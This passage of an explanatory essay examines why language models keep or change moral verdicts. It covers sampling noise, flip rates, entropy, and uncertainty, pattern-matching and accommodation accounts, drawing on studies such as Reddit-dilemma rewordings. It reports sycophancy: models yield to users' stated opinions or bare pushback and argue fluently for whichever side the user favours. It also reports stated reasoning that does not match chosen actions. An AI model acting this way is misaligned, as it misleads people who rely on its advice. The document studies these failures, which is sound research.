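# Why AI Models Hold Firm on Some Moral Questions and Change Their Answers on Others

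## What it means for a moral judgment to be stable or fragile

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are computer programs that have learned from a huge body of text to continue whatever text a user gives them. People ask these chatbots moral questions, such as whether to report a colleague or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. Researchers who put the same moral question to a model many times have found that on some questions its verdict stays the same however they ask, while on others it changes when they reword the question, disagree with the answer, add context or replace the text with a picture. A moral judgment is stable if it stays the same under such changes and fragile if it does not.

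Some changes to a question ought to change the answer, so fragility is not always a fault. Much apparent fragility is also just randomness in how language models produce text. The experimental results are hard to interpret without accounting for both.

### One promise, asked four ways

Suppose someone has promised to meet a friend for coffee at three but would now rather stay at home. They ask a model whether it is all right to cancel, and the model's answer is no. A researcher can test how firm that verdict is by asking again in a chattier style ("told a mate I'd get coffee, can't be bothered, ok to bail?"). The researcher can also dispute the answer by replying only "I don't think that's right", which is usually called *pushback*, or add a fact, such as that the asker's child has just had a medical emergency. With a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, a picture can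 replace part of the description, such as a photograph of the friend waiting at the café table. We can call any change made to test a verdict in this way *pressure*.

Only the medical emergency should change the verdict. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example: one ought normally to keep a promise to meet for coffee, but not when one's child needs urgent care. A model that kept answering "no" would be perfectly stable but would be giving terrible advice. Chatty wording, a bare expression of disagreement, and a photograph that shows only what the text had already described have no bearing on whether to keep the promise, so they should leave the verdict unchanged.

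Philosophers call reasoning of this kind *defeasible*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as reasoning that is rationally compelling but not deductively valid, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but further information can defeat it. Defeasible reasoning therefore lacks monotonicity, the property of deductive reasoning that a conclusion still follows when any premises are added. The prima facie obligations that the philosopher David Ross discussed in 1930 are defeasible in this way. A promise gives good grounds for thinking that one ought to keep it, but further information can defeat those grounds.

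John Pollock's theory of defeaters separates *rebutting* defeaters, which support the opposite conclusion, from *undercutting* defeaters, which break the usual link between premises and conclusion. The child's emergency is a rebutting defeater. The promise still counts for something (the friend deserves a call and an apology), but there is now a stronger reason to break it. If the friend texts "only come if you feel like it", the text is an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason to turn up without adding a reason to cancel. Jonathan Dancy holds that a fact can even reverse a reason. Pleasure normally counts in favour of an act, but it counts against the act if the people it pleases are enjoying someone else's suffering.

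Computer scientists have designed tasks for language models about how context changes moral judgments. In *ClarifyDelphi* (2022), the task is to find the question whose answer would most strengthen or weaken the default judgment of a situation described without context, such as lying to a friend. In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (2023), Rao, Jiang and colleagues collected 1.2 million contexts and rationales that make about 115,000 actions more or less acceptable.

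Whether a judgment counts as stable or fragile depends on which facts are relevant. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, give the case of a passer-by who finds an injured person in the street. The injury matters, and the person's apparent age or vulnerability may matter, but the day of the week and the lighting do not. People sort such facts easily, but experimenters find it harder, because a change meant to be irrelevant may add a relevant fact. Pushback may include a reason ("she told me she'd be busy anyway"), and a photograph may show that the friend is crying. Even retelling the same events in the third person can alter who seems to have acted and with what intent, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, concede about their own rewrites of Reddit dilemmas. When a study reports that an irrelevant change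 moved a model's verdicts, it is worth checking whether the change was in fact irrelevant.

### Why the same question gets different answers

A model writes its reply one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

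The system then picks the token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. A low *temperature* ($T$) concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and at zero the system picks the single most likely one.

Suppose that at temperature 1 the next token is "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3. Two runs of the same question will then disagree 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become roughly 0.84 and 0.16, and disagreement falls to 26%. At temperature zero it should vanish, although the model's underlying scores haven't changed. How steady a model looks therefore depends partly on the temperature setting, and a model can give the same answer every time at temperature zero even when its scores for "yes" and "no" are nearly tied.

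In practice, even a temperature of zero does not remove the variation. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, a model whose weights anyone can download, and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". They differed because computers round when they add numbers of very different sizes, so the order of addition affects the last digits. Servers process users' requests in batches, and the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is, affects that order. With software that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 responses were the same.

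*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that this computing noise has a negligible effect on tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8, where a closely contested verdict would fall. Some models give users no control over temperature, including GPT-5, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Researchers therefore have to ask the same question repeatedly and count how often each answer appears.

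What a study counts as a model's judgment depends on the answer format. A *forced-choice* prompt requires the model to pick from a list of verdicts. A *free-form* prompt lets the model reply in its own words, and a person or a second model then assigns the reply to a category. Forced-choice answers are easy to compare, but Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, points out that a printed "yes" is at once a verdict, a particular word, and an option in a particular position. A change in the answer may be due to any of the three. Free-form answers avoid that problem, but the person or model sorting them can misread them.

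### Flips, noise and entropy

A *flip* is a change in a model's moral verdict between two versions of the same question. The *flip rate* of an alteration is the share of questions on which it changes the verdict.

A model sometimes changes its verdict when it is asked exactly the same moral question again. The rate at which this happens is its *noise floor*. Suppose researchers reword 1,000 moral questions and 70 verdicts flip, but 80 flip when they repeat the original questions unchanged. The 7% flip rate after rewording is below the 8% noise floor, so there are no grounds for attributing any of the 70 flips to the rewording. If the noise floor were 1%, the same 7% would be decent evidence that wording mattered.

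Researchers need to count the floor and the flips in the same way, but do not always do so. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva, the floor is the share of dilemmas on which three unchanged runs were not unanimous, whereas the flip rate compares one altered run with the majority of those three. This makes the floor higher, because three runs have more chances to disagree than one. If only two verdicts are possible, the probability that one further unchanged run departs from the majority is between a third and two-thirds of the probability that three runs are not unanimous. An 8% floor on the three-run count would therefore fall to about 3% to 5% if counted in the same way as the flips, and a 7% flip rate would exceed it.

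The reference verdict is also uncertain. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 runs. The Reddit study used three runs, and Tennant and colleagues, citing cost, used a single random seed.

Overall scores can hide most of this. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which also concerns a model acting as judge, an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by only about one point but changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes, because gains and losses largely cancelled out. The noise floor for an average therefore can't be used for single verdicts, and readers need to check which of the two a study reports. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) reports averages,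 measuring how often a model picked one option over many trials. Rerunning the unchanged prompts moved that rate by 1.1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. Adding a short cue, such as a user's stated preference, moved it by 12.3 to 17.7 points, well above the noise. The study tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, which newer models have since overtaken.

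A noise floor describes a whole set of questions. For a single question the corresponding idea is *self-consistency*, or how concentrated a model's verdicts are over repeated runs with nothing changed. One measure of it is *normalized entropy*. If there are $K$ possible verdicts and $p_k$ is the share of runs that return verdict $k$, then

$$\text{normalized entropy} = \frac{-\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

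Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a verdict that never occurs adds nothing to the sum. The score is 0 if every run gives the same verdict and 1 if all verdicts are equally common.

Suppose a model answers the coffee question 15 times, choosing each time from five verdicts: the asker would be at fault, the friend would, both would, neither would, or there is too little information. If 12 runs blame the asker and 3 blame neither person, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The sum −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) is about 0.50, and dividing it by ln 5, about 1.61, gives a score of 0.31. Other splits score as follows.

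| Verdicts over 15 runs | Normalized entropy |
|---|---|
| 15 to 0 | 0 |
| 14 to 1 | 0.15 |
| 12 to 3 | 0.31 |
| 8 to 7 | 0.43 |
| 3 each for all five | 1 |

An even split between two verdicts scores only 0.43, because the other three verdicts never appear. The score also doesn't depend on which verdicts the split is between. A split between "the asker is at fault" and "nobody is" scores the same as one between "the asker is at fault" and "both are", though only the first reverses the advice on whether the asker would do wrong. With only 15 runs, a verdict that the model gives 5% of the time has a 46% chance of never appearing.

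### What a stable answer leaves open

A low flip rate and low entropy show that a verdict is stable, but not that the model is confident, correct, or responsive to the right reasons.

Confidence of tone is the easiest to separate. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva retold dilemmas in the third person, the models' explanations became slightly more assertive, with more words like "clearly" relative to words like "perhaps". Yet that retelling flipped more verdicts than any other edit they made to the stories. (They tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B, all of which have newer successors.)

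A stable answer can still be wrong, and this is most visible in fields that have an answer key. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer that a model repeats, with the same meaning, in all 15 further samples. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models had to pick out genes that met a statistical threshold. They returned nearly the same list on every run, but some of the lists had no gene in common with the reference answer. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models which applied medical concepts more consistently were more prone to known mistakes, after allowing for their scores on medical benchmarks. That association held between models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would fall.

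Moral questions rarely have agreed answers to check a model against, but inconsistency can still be informative. Tennant and colleagues compare a model that reverses its verdict after an irrelevant change to one that claims 3 + 1 = 4 and 1 + 3 = 5. The contradiction reveals a mistake even if nobody checks the reasoning. This comparison is fair when one verdict is clearly better, but weaker when both options are defensible, because someone who finds them equally acceptable could recommend either on different days without making a mistake. Consistent verdicts aren't necessarily correct either, since a model can make the same mistake every time.

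Responsiveness to reasons is harder to establish from verdicts alone. Kilov and colleagues imagine a system that perfectly predicts how people answer mathematical questions. It would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller, but nobody would credit it with mathematical competence. Matching people's moral verdicts has the same limitation. A better test includes some changes that should alter the verdict and some that should not. A program that replied "keep your promise" to everything would have a flip rate, a noise floor and an entropy of zero, but it would fail this test because it would still tell the parent to go to the café.

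Real models can show a milder version of this. Of the four that Tennant and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one not significantly swayed by users' stated opinions, but it also responded least to relevant new facts. In dilemmas about what an AI agent should do, a new fact in favour of acting moved its judgment by an average of only 0.15 on a scale from −1 to 1. This could be rigidity or a sensible reluctance to recommend that an AI system take risky action, and counting how often its answers flip cannot show which.

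## Three explanations of why moral answers change

Suppose a model advises someone to keep a coffee date, but says cancelling is fine when the same person asks in chattier words. If such changes clearly exceed the noise floor, the wording is having some effect, which has at least three possible explanations. On the *uncertainty view*, the question is close, the model detects that the considerations are nearly balanced, and a small change in wording is enough to change its answer. On the *pattern-matching view*, the model's answer depends on features of the text that resemble its training data, and the chatty version resembles different writing. On the *accommodation view*, the model adjusts its answer to suit someone who seems to want permission.

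Few researchers defend only one of these explanations, and a single changed answer can have more than one cause. The cause still matters to anyone who takes the model's advice. If a question is close, a changed answer does little harm as long as the model admits this. A model that judges by resemblance gives people much less reason to trust even its steady answers.

### Closely balanced questions

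Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about moral or evaluative matters rather than about the facts (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, *Moral Uncertainty*, 2020). In the book's example, Alice has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in either case, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether it would be wrong to eat out.

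In their framework Alice has a *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several moral theories. Each theory rates her options by their *choiceworthiness*, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where the theories' ratings share a scale, which they often do not, the default rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

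$$EC(A) = \sum_i C(T_i)\, CW_i(A)$$

Here $C(T_i)$ is the credence in theory $T_i$, and $CW_i(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$ according to that theory.

An agent can be deeply unsure about morality and still answer the same way every time, which matters for language models. To use invented numbers, suppose Alice has credence $p$ in a demanding theory, on which donating beats dining by 10 units, and credence $1-p$ in a permissive theory, on which dining beats donating by 2. Donating then leads by $10p - 2(1-p)$, or $12p - 2$. At $p = 0.5$, Alice is as unsure as she can be between the theories, yet donating leads by 4 units, and at $p = 0.4$ it still leads by 2.8. The options tie only at $p = 1/6$, where Alice is fairly confident of the permissive theory but a tiny shift in her credence can change her answer. Answers are easy to change when the options are nearly tied, which may or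 may not be when the agent is most unsure about the theories.

On the uncertainty view, language models learn from writing in which people weigh reasons against each other, and on some questions those reasons are nearly balanced. If a model has learned how much each reason counts, its scores for "yes" and "no" should be close on those questions and far apart on others. An irrelevant change in wording could then change its answer on whether to report a colleague for slightly padding an expense claim, but not on whether to poison someone. On this account, some fragility is a good sign, and a model that gave one firm answer to every hard dilemma would be overconfident.

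It is less clear what uncertainty would mean in a system without settled beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* separates what someone ought to do given their own credences from what they ought to do given their evidence. The second standard doesn't depend on the model's psychology, because the available reasons can be closely balanced whoever considers them. But that balance alone wouldn't explain why a model changes its answer. Something in the model has to reflect the balance, and the most convenient candidate is the spread of its answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use normalized entropy, a measure of that spread, to measure the model's uncertainty. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, go further. They ask models to place a judgment on a seven-point scale and treat the probabilities assigned to the seven points as the model's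 "belief state".

There are good reasons to doubt that such a spread is a credence. A person with credence 0.7 that cancelling would be wrong says "probably wrong" every day, rather than "wrong" on seven days out of ten and "fine" on the other three. Lowering the temperature also narrows the spread without changing the model's grasp of the question. And the probabilities are probabilities of words. A model that has learned that 70% of writers condemn cancelling on a friend might assign 0.7 to "wrong" on that basis alone, much as a pollster can report that 70% of voters back a policy without having a view of it. Later training can also distort these probabilities. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions tracked how often it was right quite well before the training that made it a chatbot, and noticeably less well afterwards.

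A defender can answer that something is a credence if it functions as one, which means it shifts with evidence, fits with credences in related claims and guides choices. Suppose a model's spread of answers on the coffee question moves sharply when the child falls ill, stays about the same when only the wording changes, and goes along with cautious advice, such as texting the friend to ask to reschedule. Refusing to call that spread a credence then starts to look like a quibble. This seems to me the right way to settle the matter, since experiments can test it.

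Stated doubt is another candidate, though it may not match the choices a model makes. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* describes a study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted about hard trade-offs and then chose decisively. The press release treats this gap as troubling, and it may be, but Alice at $p = 0.5$ would also be torn between theories and still donate every time. It would count against the uncertainty view if a model's stated doubt were unrelated to how easily its verdict changes.

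A different objection is that unsure agents shouldn't choose at random. In a case that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Frank Jackson, a doctor called Jill can prescribe drug A, which will relieve a skin complaint without fully curing it, or drugs B and C, one of which will cure the patient and the other kill him. Jill can't tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, B and C each have an expected value of 0 and A has 90, so Jill should prescribe A every time. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, apply similar thinking to AI agents. They accept that declining to act can be a valid response to moral uncertainty, and they count an agent that always waits for a human as decisive. They object to an agent that treats indistinguishable cases in opposite ways. In one of their scenarios, a support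 agent decides whether to sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and it is hard to see how doubt could justify selling to one such customer but not the next.

A forced-choice prompt, though, may rule out a cautious answer by allowing only "yes" or "no", so an agent who finds both acceptable has to settle on one. In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser called this *picking*, as opposed to choosing. A shopper facing identical tins of soup, for example, takes one without having a reason to prefer it. Picking can excuse many flips in close cases, but it can't explain why they would lean one way. If verdicts on close questions keep moving towards the user's opinion, the closeness explains why a small influence was enough to move them, but the source of that influence still needs explaining.

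### Resemblance to the training text

The best-known statement of the pattern-matching view is *A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities. They distinguish moral *performance*, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral *competence*, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The *facsimile problem* is the difficulty of telling these apart. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) argue that the problem arises because nothing in a model's architecture guarantees that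 the process behind a moral answer has the structure of the reasoning the answer appears to reflect.

In the coffee date example, a model might answer "keep your promise" because a friend is counting on the asker, or because the advice columns and forum threads it was trained on mostly disapprove of breaking plans with a friend. In an ordinary case, both processes give the same answer and often the same explanation. They differ only when a case resembles the ones in those columns and threads but its facts support a different answer.

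That is why Haas and colleagues call for adversarial tests, which are designed to make a facsimile fail. In the UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site, the philosopher Joshua May, one of the paper's co-authors, explains that moral tests designed for people are of little use because models have in effect been trained on the questions and on commentary about the answers. Researchers need cases that models have not been trained on. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who is also a half-brother. This case presumably works because it evokes the vocabulary of incest but lacks what makes incest wrong. Researchers also need to add and remove relevant and irrelevant details, like the child's emergency and the chatty wording in the coffee example.

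This becomes an argument from changed answers when Tennant and colleagues compare a model that changes its moral answers to one that gets 3 + 1 right and 1 + 3 wrong. The argument is strong when a verdict changes because someone listed the same two considerations in a different order, since order is as irrelevant to the dilemma as it is to the sum.

Even when a dilemma has no obvious right answer, a model's verdict should not depend on which option is presented first. If both options are defensible, they are defensible in either order, and a good adviser would say so both times.

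A flip shows that a model's reasoning went wrong at least once, but it doesn't prove that the model can't reason about morality. Someone who adds up a long column of figures twice and gets two totals has made a mistake, but we don't conclude that they can't add. This is the distinction between competence and performance, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* traces to the linguist Noam Chomsky. For Chomsky, competence is a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and performance is the use of that knowledge on a given occasion, so a speaker who garbles a sentence may still know the grammar. To show that there was no moral reasoning behind a model's answers, we would need to know more about when its errors occur and what they depend on.

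Philosophers have already had a version of this argument about people. In *Framing Moral Intuitions* (2008), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong cited experiments in which people's moral judgments changed with the wording of a case or the order in which cases were presented. Wording and order can't affect whether an act is wrong, so when a judgment changes with them, at least one version of it is mistaken. He concluded that people aren't justified in relying on their moral intuitions without independent confirmation. He was arguing against moral intuitionism, the theory that we can be justified in some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else.

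Anyone who treats flips as proof that a model is only mimicking moral judgment, with no grasp of morality, would have to say the same of most people, and almost nobody believes that. Sinnott-Armstrong could accept the parallel, since the original argument was about people. But its conclusion concerned justification. It left open whether people reason about morality, and said only that they should check an intuition before relying on it. Applied to language models, the argument supports a modest precaution, which is to ask again in different words before relying on a verdict. Some judgments need less checking because framing doesn't change them, such as the judgment that torturing children for fun is wrong, which people don't abandon because a questionnaire puts its questions in a different order.

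A proponent of the pattern-matching view therefore can't infer mimicry from flips alone, and has to show that models flip where people don't, or for reasons people wouldn't share. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest a mechanism that would produce such flips. A chatty first-person account and a formal third-person one can contain the same moral facts but lie in very different regions of the training data. A system that relies on resemblance would then have a reason to judge them differently, even though a person who noticed that the facts were the same would not.

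Some philosophers think the view that models reason poorly about ethics is out of date. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* says that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and invites doubters to try their own dilemmas on the best models with reasoning switched on. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that research in this area has overstated how badly models do. Both pieces give reasons to doubt that models are clumsy about ethics, but they bear less directly on the facsimile problem, which arises because the answers are good. The system that Kilov and colleagues imagine, which predicts people's answers to mathematical questions without understanding them, would also look impressive in conversation.

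Cross-examination is a harder test, because a model that only imitates moral reasoning should fail when someone challenges particular steps of its argument. Henselmans and colleagues had a model give a verdict on a dilemma, identified the type of argument it had used, and then asked it the standard critical questions for that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are. The nine models they tested, which included Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (all since superseded), mostly defended their arguments well. This is evidence against the simplest form of the pattern-matching view, that a model has a stock answer and no reasoning behind it. It is weaker evidence against a subtler form, because the training data also contains many examples of people defending their arguments, and because the graders were also language models.

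*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) calls the subtler possibility *moral ventriloquism*. The study sorted models' explanations by the stages of moral development that psychologists use for people, and nearly all of them fell in the highest stages, whatever the model's size. In some models, the high-stage explanation didn't match the action chosen. The study infers from correlations that alignment training, which developers use to make models behave acceptably, teaches the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally precedes it. Sounding the same on every dilemma is some evidence for this, but a model could also have learned good moral reasoning without going through the stages children do. The missing development is therefore weak evidence without the mismatch between words and actions.

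### Fitting the answer to the asker

The UAB Reporter's article opens with the question of whether AI knows what it is talking about on moral problems or is telling us what it thinks we want to hear. These are different worries, because a model might recognize that cancelling on the friend is shabby and still say that it's fine.

Training can make a model more likely to agree with users. After a model has learned to continue text, developers usually have people compare pairs of replies and mark the one they prefer. They train a second model to predict those preferences, then adjust the first so that its replies score well. The first model therefore learns to give replies that people tend to like, and people tend to like agreement. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply if it matched the user's views.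 *Sycophancy* here means moving towards a user's view because the user holds it, and not because of any reason the user has given.

The view covers more than flattery. Developers also train models to take on roles, and businesses deploy them as tutors, companions or support agents with instructions to suit. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), compare a chatbot to an actor improvising a part that the conversation so far has specified. On this account, a model gives the verdict that fits its part. Someone who writes "can't be bothered, ok to bail?" seems to want a friend's reply, whereas someone who sets out the same facts in the third person and asks who is at fault seems to want a judge's. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva interpret their own results partly in this way. They suggest that models take the narrator's perspective as a cue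 to the social situation, so retelling a story from a different perspective changes what the model infers about the situation even when the events stay the same.

A model can change its answer in this way without being uncertain, just as a barrister can argue either side of a case while being sure who is guilty. It can also do so without being ignorant. On factual questions, models sometimes give a correct answer and then abandon it when a user disputes it. Something similar may happen with moral questions, where the model can change its reasoning along with its verdict. Tennant and colleagues use the term *moral deliberative sycophancy* for cases where a model adapts both to the user's outlook. A reader who saw only one of the conversations would find a coherent argument and no sign that the model would have argued just as fluently for the opposite.

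Models should sometimes adapt their moral answers to the user. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue that reasonable people's moral outlooks differ too much for models to be graded against a single answer key. They want tests of whether a model's views are reasonable and consistent and whether users can steer it. A model might properly give a hospice chaplain and a secular ethics teacher different help with the same question. It can also be right for a model to yield in an argument. Henselmans and colleagues note that dialogue is pointless with someone who never retracts a claim, however strong the counterargument, and equally pointless with someone who keeps evading commitment.

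The main weakness of the accommodation view is that it can explain almost any flip after the fact, because one can usually imagine a different sort of person who would have written the edited version. To make the view worth testing, its proponents have to specify in advance which cues matter and in which direction they shift the answer. The view should also be less able to explain flips that follow edits carrying no information about who is asking, such as swapping the order of options A and B in a list. These flips are better evidence for one of the other views.

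Wang and Koch supply some of the missing detail. They treat yielding and resisting as two results of a single process, which depends on how far the other view is from the model's own, who is said to hold it and how many others support it. Most of the eight models they tested, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen-3.7-Max, adopted nearby positions much more readily than distant ones. Distance shouldn't matter if a model treats agreement as an end in itself, so if this is accommodation, it has limits. The pattern also fits the uncertainty view rather well, since the model may already have found a nearby position almost as good as its own.

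Accommodation and pattern matching may involve the same mechanism, but they predict different behavior. If a model has no opinion apart from the roles it plays, then suiting its answer to the asker may just mean continuing the conversation as similar conversations in its training data would go. Accommodation still predicts that verdicts will settle down once a prompt fixes who is asking and what they want, even if the wording keeps changing. If the verdicts instead depend on the prompt's resemblance to the training text, fixing the audience should help only a little.

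### Where the predictions differ

All three views are consistent with models changing their answers on close questions, so evidence that models waver over hard dilemmas does little to show which view is right. Questions on which people agree are a better test. If a trivial edit makes a model reverse its answer on a clear case, the uncertainty view cannot explain the reversal unless the model mistook the case for a close one.

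Consensus is a poor test for a different reason, which is that all three explanations predict stable answers where people agree. On those questions, the considerations usually favor one side, most of the training text supports that side, and few users want to hear the opposite. Unfamiliar cases are more useful. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, argue from machine learning research that models are likely to differ from people on novel material, as one would expect from pattern matching. But a new case has to be as easy to judge as the familiar one it replaces, or difficulty could explain the result.

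Good reasons should change a model's answers on any of these views, so the useful evidence is how the answers change. Libert and colleagues raise in steps a single morally relevant quantity, such as the price of the upgrade offered to the elderly customer. A coherent agent may change its verdict once, at some threshold, but should not go back and forth as the price rises. An agent that recognizes when considerations are closely balanced would give mixed answers near the threshold and steady ones on either side. Mixed answers across the whole range would look more like a response to wording.

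| Test | Uncertainty view | Pattern-matching view | Accommodation view | Shared prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People agree on the verdict | Few flips, because one side clearly outweighs the other | Few flips, because the training text mostly points one way | Few flips, because most users want the same answer | Yes, all three: cannot decide between them |
| The case is new but easy to judge | Stable | More flips or errors, above all if it resembles a familiar case with the opposite answer | Stable, unless it suggests a different asker or task | Shared by the uncertainty and accommodation views |
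| Irrelevant wording changes | Flips in close cases only, with no consistent direction | Flips even in clear cases, if the new wording resembles different texts | Flips if the wording suggests a different asker or purpose | Flips in close cases: shared. Clear cases can decide |
| Pushback without a reason | Little movement in clear cases, some in close ones | Movement that follows how similar exchanges usually continue | Movement towards the user, even in clear cases | Movement in close cases: shared. Clear cases can decide |
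| Good reasons | Movement in proportion to the reason's strength, whoever gives it | Movement if the reason is of a familiar kind, and perhaps for an empty one phrased like it | More movement when the reason favours what the user wants | Movement as such: shared. Its size and direction can decide |
| A picture replaces text and shows the same facts | Stable in clear cases | Flips even in clear cases, because pictures call up different associations | Stable, unless the picture changes the apparent task or audience | Stability in clear cases: shared by the uncertainty and accommodation views |

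## Rewording the question and changing the answer format

A model that judges what happened should give the same verdict however the story is told and whatever form the answer takes. The largest test of this is van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of Reddit dilemmas. Small edits to a story changed few verdicts, but retelling it or asking for the verdict in a different way changed many.

The study used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. All the posts date from January to March 2025, which makes it less likely that the models had trained on them. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven altered versions of each post. Three made a small edit: removing a sentence, changing a trivial detail, or adding an irrelevant remark, such as one about the weather. Two retold the whole story, and six added a line meant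 to sway the verdict. The four models in the table below then blamed the narrator, the other person, both or neither, or said that the post gave too little information. The study compared the resulting 129,156 judgments of altered posts with each model's majority verdict on the original.

| Share of verdicts that changed | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5 72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
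| Nothing changed (three runs not unanimous) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Small edit | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Story retold | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation before verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% | 22.8% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% | 55% |

The last three rows come from a much smaller sample, so they are not directly comparable with the rows above them.

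### Small edits and paraphrases

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% flip rate for small edits as noise because it is below the 8.3% noise floor. Counted the same way as the flip rate, however, the floor would be roughly 1% to 3% for GPT-4.1 and 4% to 9% for DeepSeek V3. Small edits therefore probably changed about 5% of GPT-4.1's verdicts, while DeepSeek's flips may all have been noise. In one small edit, Gemini deleted the sentence giving the narrator's height, age and weight from a post about body image, and at least three of the four models changed their verdict.

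Two studies from 2024 appear to disagree about whether paraphrasing matters. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) used about 8,000 questions in four languages to compare answers to paraphrases such as "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" The larger models, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o, were about as consistent across paraphrases as the 81 people who took the same test. Matching those people is a respectable result because each person answered every paraphrase of a question and could easily have noticed the repetition.

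Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *SaGE*. They asked 11 models 10,000 moral questions, each paraphrased five ways, and scored how consistent the answers were. The best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored only 0.681, and GPT-4 scored 0.641. But the score depends on how similar the written answers are in meaning, whereas Moore and colleagues compared the probabilities that models gave to fixed options. One reply might advise against a lie because it would damage trust, and another because it would probably be discovered. These replies give the same verdict but would lower the *SaGE* score, so the two results are compatible. All of these models are now old, and neither study is strong evidence about current ones.

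Bonagiri and colleagues also found that raising the temperature made a model's answers less alike when they repeated the same question, but made almost no difference when they paraphrased it. A low temperature can therefore make a model look consistent when someone repeats a question, even if its answers still change when someone rewords it.

### When the narrator changes, so do the labels

Retelling the story flipped 24.3% of verdicts, far more than noise could explain. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, verdicts stayed the same after the small edits but flipped in a retelling. The study's appendices cast considerable doubt on the natural interpretation, which is that models pay attention to who is telling the story.

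One of the two retellings changes the narrator to the third person. The other stays in the first person and removes the Reddit jargon, so that "AITA for saying spousal love is conditional?" becomes "Am I at fault for saying spousal love is conditional?" The third-person version flipped 27.3% of verdicts and the first-person version flipped 21.3%, so most of the apparent effect of changing the narrator occurs even when the narrator stays the same.

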